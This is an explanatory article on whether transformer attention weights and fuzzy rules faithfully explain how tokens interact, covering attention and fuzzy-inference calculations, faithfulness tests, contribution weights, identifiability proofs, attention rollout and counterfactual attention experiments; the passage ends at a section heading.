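# Do attention weights or fuzzy rules faithfully explain how tokens interact in a neural model?

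## Attention weights, fuzzy rules and what a faithful explanation is

A transformer is a neural network that computes a prediction from a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is usually a word piece. In some forecasting models, it is the whole recorded history of one variable, such as temperature. The model's internal representation of a token depends on the content of other tokens, so "bank" can be represented differently next to "river" than next to "loan". Attention is the component that carries content from one position to another. For each token, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Each weight is the share that one token's content gets in the result.

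Attention weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map over the input, so people often use them to explain a model's output, taking the tokens with the most weight to be the ones that mattered. Some researchers prefer models that work with fuzzy rules, which are if-then statements whose conditions can be partly true, because a person can read the rules. A heat map or a list of rules is a faithful explanation if it correctly describes what the model computed.

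Doctors already encounter explanations based on attention weights. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned a LLaMA-3 language model with about 8 billion parameters to sort surgical patients into five risk classes from their records. They averaged the attention weights in the model's final layer and used them to rank phrases by their contribution to the class. If "renal impairment" ranks first, an anaesthetist will probably conclude that the patient's kidney trouble pushed the model towards a higher class. Kidney trouble does raise surgical risk, but that doesn't show whether the phrase affected the model's calculation in this way.

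Few medical studies test whether their explanations are faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that attached explanations to dental AI models. Twenty-seven judged the explanations only qualitatively, and two removed something and measured the effect. Most of the 61 used heat maps from other methods, not attention weights. The systematic review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reports that many researchers who work with clinical recordings interpret attention weights or similar maps from a handful of examples, with no statistics.

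### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer along with a calculation they named scaled dot-product attention. Each token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers. The layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys set the attention weights, and values are what the layer averages. For any one token the steps are these:

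1. Take the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token, its own included. (Multiply the matching entries and add up the products.)
2. Divide each result by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key. This gives the scores.
3. Apply the softmax function: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights.
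4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

If the queries, keys and values of all the tokens are the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division in step 2 is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows learning.

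This example uses invented numbers to compute the attention output at "good" from the three tokens "not", "very" and "good". The query of "good" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Keys have four entries, so step 2 divides by 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | e to the score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (−2, 1) |
| very | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
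| good | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (4, 0) |

The output is 0.665 × (−2, 1) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (4, 0) = (−0.97, 0.91). A heat map for "good" would show "not" darkest, then "very", with "good" almost white. Many people would find that sensible, since "not" reverses the meaning of the phrase.

A real transformer repeats this many times. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and so its own weights, then concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. A residual connection adds that result to the token's vector from before the attention step, so the old content stays in the sum whatever the weights are. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection, and the next layer starts from the resulting vectors. In models that generate text, each layer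 also masks later tokens, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The original model had six layers in its encoder, the half that reads the input, and eight heads in each layer. That makes 48 tables of attention weights for a single sentence, not counting the decoder, which writes the output. A single heat map therefore shows either one head or an average over several. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "not" may also already contain content from "very" and "good". Bastings and Filippova (2020) make this point in *The elephant in the interpretability room* when they describe attention weights as a reading taken at one point in the computation.

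It is easy to see why people took attention weights for an explanation. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a "side benefit", self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they saw heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, contrast the weights with the opaque internal states of earlier recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Attention gives an explicit map from token to token that looks something like the way people read. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists "some interpretability" among the advantages of attention, on the grounds that the weights show which positions the model treats as relevant.

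### How a fuzzy rule works

An ordinary set either contains a number or does not. A fuzzy set contains it to a degree between 0 and 1, and a membership function gives the degree. A common choice is the Gaussian, or bell curve, with a centre c and a width σ:

$$\mu(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If "high temperature" is centred at 30 °C with a width of 5 °C, then 30 °C is high to degree 1, 25 °C to degree 0.61, and 15 °C to degree 0.01.

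A fuzzy rule joins such conditions with AND and attaches a conclusion. In the older kind of system, which goes back to Lotfi Zadeh, the conclusion is itself a fuzzy set. In a Takagi-Sugeno system it is an ordinary formula in the inputs, usually a linear one, and this is the kind that fits most easily into a neural network, since its output is already a plain number. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, set out the calculation (the K stands for Kang, a third name that many authors add). For rule k, multiply the membership degrees of its conditions to get the firing strength f_k. Divide each firing strength by the sum over all the rules. Then use these normalised strengths to average the rules' outputs y_k:

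$$f_k=\prod_{i}\mu_{k,i}(x_i),\qquad \bar f_k=\frac{f_k}{\sum_m f_m},\qquad y=\sum_k \bar f_k\,y_k$$

Here is an invented system with two rules for electricity demand in megawatts:

- If temperature is high and humidity is high, then demand = 2 × temperature + 0.5 × humidity + 20.
- If temperature is low and humidity is low, then demand = 85 − temperature.

Let "low temperature" have its centre at 15 °C, again with a width of 5. Let "high humidity" and "low humidity" have centres at 80% and 40%, each with a width of 20. For a day with a temperature of 25 °C and 60% humidity, the calculation is as follows.

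| Rule | Temperature condition | Humidity condition | Firing strength | Normalised | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and high | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.818 | 100 |
| Low and low | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.182 | 60 |

The forecast is 0.818 × 100 + 0.182 × 60, or about 92.7 megawatts. A person can explain in words that the first rule dominated because the day mostly fit the description "hot and humid".

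The last two steps are equivalent to a softmax. A product of Gaussians is e raised to a sum, and here the sums are −1 for the first rule and −2.5 for the second. Softmax applied to −1 and −2.5 gives 0.818 and 0.182, which are the normalised firing strengths. Wu and colleagues use this identity to show that a Takagi-Sugeno system with Gaussian memberships computes the same function as a mixture of experts, a neural design that uses a softmax to weight the contributions of several sub-models. Attention and fuzzy inference therefore both end in a weighted average with softmax weights, but attention weights tokens, while a fuzzy system weights rules, each with a condition that a person can read.

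Wu and colleagues write that a well-known advantage of fuzzy systems is that one can see how the system works by looking at each rule, but that this advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows and as each input activates more of them. With d inputs and p membership functions for each, a full set has p to the power d rules, so three functions on each of ten inputs give 59,049 rules.

Several groups have built fuzzy calculations into transformers. For example, *FISformer* (Haznedar and Karacan, 2026) replaces the dot product between queries and keys with fuzzy rules and describes the resulting weights as interpretable.

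### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

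They also invent a system that has one of the two qualities without the other. It colours words in a text to explain a classifier's decisions. When the classifier is right, the system colours random content words, and when the classifier is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with coloured punctuation, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the colouring has nothing to do with how the classifier decided. If a study measured only how well the users did, the explanations would appear to be a success.

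*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with random labels, so that it could do no better than guess. Many saliency methods, which score each pixel by its influence on the output, still produced a sensible-looking outline of the digit. Conversely, Kadem and Zheng note that a model may solve a problem in a way no person would, and a faithful explanation of that method could look like nonsense.

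Explanations can also fail to help people. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups and tested how well they could predict when an image classifier would be right. The groups that saw "attention" maps did not do significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. The maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, applied to a bird classifier that was not a transformer. The result is therefore about how useful heat maps are to people, and does not show whether a transformer's attention weights are faithful.

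Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, as attention was once described, that claim has to pass the same tests as an explanation added afterwards, which is directly relevant to fuzzy rules.

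Researchers can't compare an explanation with a model's true reasoning, so they test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to a few assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. The assumption is strong, since two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result. Another assumption is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so its explanations should also be similar.

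Heat maps also depend on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently of the rest. This assumption justifies erasure tests, in which a researcher deletes the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and expects the output to change. But the phrase "not very good" violates the assumption, because the effect of "not" depends on the word "good", which it reverses. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption without endorsing it.

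They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. On this view, a single counterexample refutes only the claim that a method is faithful everywhere. The method could still be good enough for sorting film reviews, even if it is useless for answering questions.

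### What is in dispute

The strongest claim about attention is that its weights rank the input tokens by how much they mattered to the output. The anaesthesia ranking and nearly every heat map presented as an explanation depend on this claim. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the dispute by testing it. If the claim holds, very different weights should produce a different output, and deleting the tokens with the most weight should change the output more than deleting others.

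Researchers also often compare attention weights with attributions, which are scores for each token from another method, such as one based on gradients. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Chaszczewicz cites work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among attribution methods, so we can't tell from a mismatch which side is wrong. Bastings and Filippova see no reason to use attention to rank input tokens for a model's developer, because saliency methods exist for that purpose and typically account for the whole path from input to output.

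A more modest claim is that attention weights show one step of the mechanism. In a narrow sense this is true by definition, because 0.665 is the share that the value of "not" received in that head. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast MRI classifiers, says that raw attention weights directly represent token interactions but give only a partial view of how information flows. It is unclear whether knowing this step helps anyone understand the model. It would help if a head did a recognisable job, such as linking a verb to its object, and disabling the head damaged that job in particular, but not much if the head's tidy pattern had no effect downstream. Kadem and Zheng argue that looking at patterns cannot distinguish these cases, and that someone has to intervene on the head and see what changes. Bastings and Filippova have doubts about using attention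 to rank tokens, but they consider studying what it does inside a model a good research goal.

Proponents of fuzzy rules claim that the rules do one or both of these jobs better than attention weights. When a model computes with its rules, a firing strength and an attention weight are equally accurate records of their own steps. To show an improvement, a proponent would have to establish that the labels match the values after training (that the set labelled "high" really covers high values), that few enough rules fire at once for a person to follow, and that changing or removing the strongest rule alters the output in the way the rule predicts. Ordinary attention would also have to do worse on the same tests and the same task. Neither a lower forecasting error nor a neat plot of membership functions is evidence for or against the claim.

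Researchers sometimes extract rules from a standard transformer after training, to imitate its behaviour. The natural first measure of such rules is fidelity, the proportion of inputs on which the rules and the model give the same answer. Low fidelity is enough to count against the rules. High fidelity shows that they predict the model's behaviour, but to conclude that they also describe its computation, one must assume that two systems with the same outputs work in the same way.

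## What the mathematics says an attention weight can and cannot show

The output of an attention head is a sum with one term for each token. Each term is the token's attention weight multiplied by a vector that the head computes from the token's content. A token with a small weight can therefore supply most of the output, even when another token has a much larger weight.

### Weight and contribution

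Cutting the matrix that combines a layer's heads into one block per head, and multiplying every value by its head's block before the averaging, gives the same result as applying the matrix afterwards. Call the product of a value and its block the projected value, ṽ. If α_ij is the weight of token j at position i, one head adds this vector at position i:

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

Suppose two tokens have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their projected values have lengths (norms) of 0.1 and 2. The first token adds a vector of length 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the second adds one of length 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A heat map of the weights would show the first token more than twice as dark, although the second adds a vector more than eight times as long.

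Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a norm-based analysis, which measures the length of α_ij ṽ_j instead of the weight. They applied it to BERT, a transformer encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that many of BERT's heads put most of their weight on the separator token, a marker between passages, or on commas and full stops. These tokens contribute little when measured by norm, because their projected values tend to be short where their weights are high. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the projected value was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. That would explain why Clark and colleagues could change the weight on the separator with hardly any effect on BERT's predictions.

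Common words such as "the" also have short projected values in BERT. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the norm of its projected value was 0.75, while rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). A heat map of weights therefore doesn't show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words in this way. Within a head, however, the norm typically stays between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, so the weight in BERT is a tolerable approximation to the norm of the weighted value, except on a few kinds of token.

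An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of weight but passes on little information. In current text generators, it is usually the first token. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) traces sinks to the softmax, which never returns exactly zero. A head's weights at each position must add up to 1, even when no token has information that is useful at that position.

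### Contribution weights

Length is not enough either, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by measuring how far each token's term points along the finished sum:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

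The contribution weights at a position add up to 1, like attention weights, but a single one can be negative or larger than 1. A negative value means that the token pulls against the output. The "not very good" example from the previous section, with its values standing in for projected values, gives these numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of value | Weight × norm | Contribution weight |
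|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.665 | 2.24 | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| very | 0.245 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| good | 0.090 | 4.00 | 0.36 | −0.20 |

By weight, "good" comes last. By norm it overtakes "very", and once direction counts it turns out to oppose the output.

The fourth column is the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone call value-weighted attention. It lacks the cosine, so it cannot distinguish a token that reinforces the output from one that works against it. In the language model Llama 3.1-8B, the cosines average about 0.012 and spread to both sides of zero, so cancellation is routine. In their experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared each term with the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so the contribution weights add up to 1 over all heads and tokens together.

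They then tested whether the measure finds the tokens that matter. In every head, they scored each token by its average contribution from its own position onwards, set the projected values of the top-scoring tokens to zero, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the ranking is good, this should raise perplexity sharply. They also zeroed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little harm. They worked up through the layers in order, so each removal affected all the layers above it. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of at most 512 tokens from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

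On GSM8K, contribution weights gave the best ranking for all four models at every removal rate, and raw attention weights gave the worst. Multiplying by the norm of the projected value helped, dividing by the norm of the output helped slightly more, and adding direction brought the largest gain. The order was the same on FineWeb-Edu, apart from some removals of top-ranked tokens in DeepSeek-7B. The two researchers also measured Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, BoolQ, Winogrande and Lambada while they removed low-ranked tokens. The model kept its accuracy up to higher removal rates when they chose the tokens by contribution weight. They report all these results only as curves, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

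The result also depends on how Cunningham and Muça Cirone treated sinks. In the main experiment they protected sinks from removal. When they lifted the protection, zeroing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Taken literally, this result favours raw attention, because the tokens it ranks highest are the ones the model can least do without. They count the collapse against attention because sinks carry no meaning. That is reasonable if the aim is to find meaningful words, but the test then no longer measures only what the model depends on. The test also works by zeroing value vectors, and raw attention is the only one of the four measures that ignores those vectors.

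In Llama 3.1-8B on FineWeb-Edu, the attention weight alone accounts for 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first, and weight and direction together account for 83%. For the first token, the weight accounts for only 8%. That token receives 0.708 of the attention on average but makes up 0.142 of the contribution. The published row for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model matches the 8-billion row to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. In the 1-billion model, the first token's contribution (0.243) exceeds its value-weighted attention (0.147), although the paper states that direction lowers the first token's share further in all the models.

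A sink affects the model's output even if it passes on little. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first token's value points slightly away from those of other tokens (a cosine of about −0.2), while the other tokens' values point slightly towards one another (about 0.2). When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. They think many small weights on ordinary tokens add up to an unwanted drift in a shared direction, and that the sink cancels part of it.

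Contribution weights can also mislead, because a token with a weight of 0 can still change the output. Suppose two tokens add the vectors (0, 1) and (1, −1), for an output of (1, 0). The first vector is perpendicular to the output, so the first token has a contribution weight of 0, yet removing that token would change the output to (1, −1). A contribution weight measures only how much a token adds along the output's direction, as a share of the output's length, and a later layer may respond to a different direction.

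### Different weights, same output

If two tokens have equal value vectors, an attention head produces the same output whether it weights them 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The rest of the model receives only that output, so its prediction is also the same, even though a heat map of the weights would highlight a different token in each case.

Different attention weights can produce the same output even when the tokens have different values. Suppose three tokens have the one-number values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

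Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this always happens once a text is long enough. Stack the projected values of n tokens as the rows of a matrix T, and write the weights at one position as a row a, so that the output is aT. Now add a row e to the weights. The output stays the same if eT = 0, and the weights still add up to 1 if the entries of e add up to 0. Both conditions fit into one equation, in which [T, 1] is T with an extra column of ones:

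$$e\,[T,\mathbf 1]=0$$

The row e has n unknown entries. A value has only d_v entries, so the rank of T (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d_v, and the rank of [T, 1] is at most d_v + 1. The solutions therefore form a space of this dimension:

$$n-\operatorname{rank}[T,\mathbf 1]\ \ge\ n-(d_v+1)$$

If n is greater than d_v + 1, some nonzero e solves the equation. Softmax weights are all positive, so adding a small enough multiple of e keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of valid weights then give the same output, and Brunner and colleagues call such weights non-identifiable. In BERT, d_v is 64, so the weights are non-identifiable for any text of 66 tokens or more. If the weights did not have to add up to 1, n > d_v would be enough. The exact condition is that the rank of [T, 1] is less than n, which shorter texts can also meet, as the two tokens with equal values do.

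This proof undermines only the claim that the output would have been different if the head had weighted the tokens differently. The head still computed one particular set of weights, which anyone can look up. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, hold that a faithful explanation has to support claims about what would have happened under different weights. They also point out that it can be harmless for different weights to give the same output. A film review may contain several favourable passages, and a high weight on any one of them could be enough for the right verdict.

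Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof covers only the second half of the calculation. Queries and keys must also be able to produce the alternative weights. Scores are dot products of vectors with d_k entries, so the table of scores has a rank of at most d_k, which was 64 in their model. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each, and calculated the scores each set would need. Every table of scores had full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

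This narrows the proof's scope but does not overturn it. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, and a random table almost never has low rank, so the experiment does not rule out special alternatives that a head could produce. They still consider the weights prone to be non-unique. They propose changing the model to use either shorter keys or values as long as the longest text. In one-layer encoders trained on ten classification datasets, neither change reduced accuracy. On film reviews, for example, the standard model with 64-entry keys scored 0.803 and the version with long values scored 0.877.

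Brunner and colleagues suggest a different remedy: without changing the model, they remove the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and call what remains effective attention. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). In BERT, effective attention equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, then differs from it more as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak that raw attention has on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found.

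The calculation also has drawbacks. In the example, its result (0, 0.2, 0.4) adds up to 0.6 instead of 1, and ranks the third token above the second even if the head used (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes that some entries can be negative or larger than 1, and that the calculation is slow because each of BERT's 144 heads needs its own matrix decomposition.

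Naim and Asher tried to repair this with "efficient attention", a projection that keeps the sum at 1. Its entries can be negative, although they claim to prove otherwise. For example, if four tokens have values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection gives 0.682, 0.394, 0.106 and −0.182. These entries still add up to 1 and give the same output, 0.06. Their experiments used an older, non-transformer design with a single attention layer. Swapping in efficient attention left the predictions nearly unchanged, which follows from the algebra. Efficient attention therefore gives a unique set of numbers for each output, but they can't be read as shares, because some may be negative, and they aren't the weights the head computed.

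### More than one layer

Everything so far concerns a single layer. From the second layer on, a position already holds content from other tokens, so an attention weight on that position applies to a mixture of content from several tokens.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input token contributes to a vector inside BERT. They used gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to the token would alter the vector. Across 408 short texts, a token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, that token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions. They could also recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest match in the same text. So a label such as "not"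 on a late-layer heat map usually names the token that contributes most to the vector, but most of the vector comes from other tokens.

One response is to trace the weights back through the layers to the input. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). For attention rollout, average the weights of all heads in layer l into one table A^(l), add the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, halve the sum so that rows still add up to 1, and multiply the tables of all N layers:

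$$R=\bar A^{(N)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)},\qquad \bar A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\left(A^{(l)}+I\right)$$

R_ij is meant to measure how much of input token j has reached position i. Suppose a model has two layers and two input tokens, p and q. After averaging with the identity, the layer-1 rows are (0.8, 0.2) for p and (0.1, 0.9) for q, and the layer-2 row for p is (0.55, 0.45). Rollout for p is then 0.55 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.45 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.485, 0.515). The raw layer-2 weights for p were 0.1 and 0.9, so a heat map of that layer would make q look nine times as important as p.

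Attention flow treats the same tables as a network of pipes, with each entry as the capacity of one pipe, and computes the largest flow that can run between a position in a high layer and an input token:

$$F_{ij}=\max_f\sum_{e\ \text{out of}\ i} f(e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le f(e)\le \text{capacity}(e)$$

The flow into each intermediate node must equal the flow out of it. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which traces flow from a translation model's output back to the source words, explains that the smallest weight on a path limits how much the path can carry. In the two-token case, the paths from p back to input p carry 0.55 and 0.1, and the paths to input q carry 0.2 and 0.45, so the flow to each input is 0.65. Rollout and flow therefore give slightly different results even in this small case. The computation needed for flow also grows with the fourth power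 of the number of tokens, so a text ten times as long takes 10,000 times the work.

Abnar and Zuidema found that both measures correlate better with gradient-based importance scores than raw weights do. But rollout is exact only under strong assumptions. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) says that token identities must combine linearly through the layers, in proportion to the attention weights. This leaves out the feed-forward networks. It also leaves out the values, so a sink counts at its full attention weight in every layer. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, add that rollout weights every head equally and does not cover the final classifier. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the word "influence" only for what the rollout table encodes, not for how the model's internal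 vectors actually evolve.

A model can be designed to fit the assumptions more closely. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, classified simulated snapshots of electrons on a lattice with a small model that has no feed-forward networks or normalisation between its two attention blocks. This model performed almost as well as a version that included them, but large language models do not have its simplified structure.

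Rollout does badly in current language models. Liang and colleagues found that its tables for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B look much the same whatever the text, with nearly all the weight on a few sink tokens. Each layer offers a route through attention and a route around it, so multiplying out the formula for N layers gives 2 to the power N paths, more than four billion for 32 layers. The weight collects on the sinks because most of these paths pass through attention many times, and each pass moves more weight there. Tables that count only paths with a few passes keep more of what is specific to the text. Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier on tables from other models and used it to identify which text a table from Qwen2-1.5B belonged to. It was right 27.9% of the time with rollout and 76.5% of the time with paths that pass through attention exactly three times.

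Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, had Llama 3.1-8B answer 350 questions about short passages and checked whether each explanation method ranked the words of the correct answer near the top. Rollout scored 0.147 out of a perfect 1, random ranking scored 0.113, and AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards from the output through the whole model, scored 0.565. A high score does not prove faithfulness, since the model might have relied on words outside the answer. But rollout also did much worse than AttnLRP (0.082 against 0.323) when they removed tokens and measured how much the generated text changed.

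The fault may lie more in how rollout combines the weights than in the weights themselves. Lan and colleagues' own method also uses only attention weights. For each input token, it takes the maximum across heads in each layer and multiplies these maxima across layers, so a token scores well only if some head attends to it strongly in every layer. This method scored 0.601, slightly above AttnLRP. Its support is purely experimental, because no derivation connects the product to what the model computes.

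Algebra can settle what an attention weight means inside one layer, but not how often other weights would give the same output in trained models. A proof that such weights could exist applies to a model with random parameters as well as to a good one. Jain and Wallace studied the question experimentally by searching trained models for very different weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged.

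## Experiments that change the attention weights

Jain and Wallace ran their tests on networks with a single attention layer, which are simpler than transformers. A bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads a text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, which serve as the values, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. In a counterfactual attention test, a researcher replaces the learned weights with others, keeps the hidden states and the final layer fixed, and checks whether the prediction changes.

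They trained these networks on seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They also used four question-answering tasks and a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Comparison with other measures of importance

Before changing any weights, Jain and Wallace compared them with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

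| Dataset | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The four classification rows give the class labelled 0 in each dataset. The averaging model in the last column has no LSTM and processes each word separately before the attention layer, so each hidden state contains information from only one word. Its much higher correlations suggest that the lower ones are caused by the LSTM, whose hidden states mix content from the whole text even though a heat map labels each one with a single word.

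Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. But the size of the disagreement depends on the statistic. In a text of several hundred words, most words are irrelevant, and Kendall's τ counts their order as much as that of the important ones. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, instead used Pearson correlation, which gives large values more influence. In their own LSTMs, attention and gradients had a correlation of 0.72 on the hockey and baseball texts and 0.80 on IMDB, though only 0.16 on one of the question-answering tasks. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged the problem, but argued that noise from irrelevant words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

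### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In their first counterfactual test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance (TVD), which for two classes is the change in the probability of either class. In many texts, shuffling hardly changed the prediction even though one word had a large weight.

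They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the learned ones but give nearly the same prediction. If α is the learned set of weights and ŷ(α) the prediction it gives, the search for one alternative α̃ is:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ. It runs from 0 when the sets are identical to 0.69 when no word has weight in both. Swapping the weights 0.9 and 0.1 between two words, for example, gives a JSD of 0.37.

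For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the learned weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Very different weights were only slightly harder to find for texts in which one word had a high learned weight.

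The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternative weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the summary almost settle the diagnosis, so the network has to attend to them. For patients without diabetes there are no such words, and changing the weights had little effect on the prediction.

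"Attention is not Explanation" concludes that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations, at least in recurrent networks. It also names two weaknesses of its adversarial test. The attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights, and a prediction may have several good explanations.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

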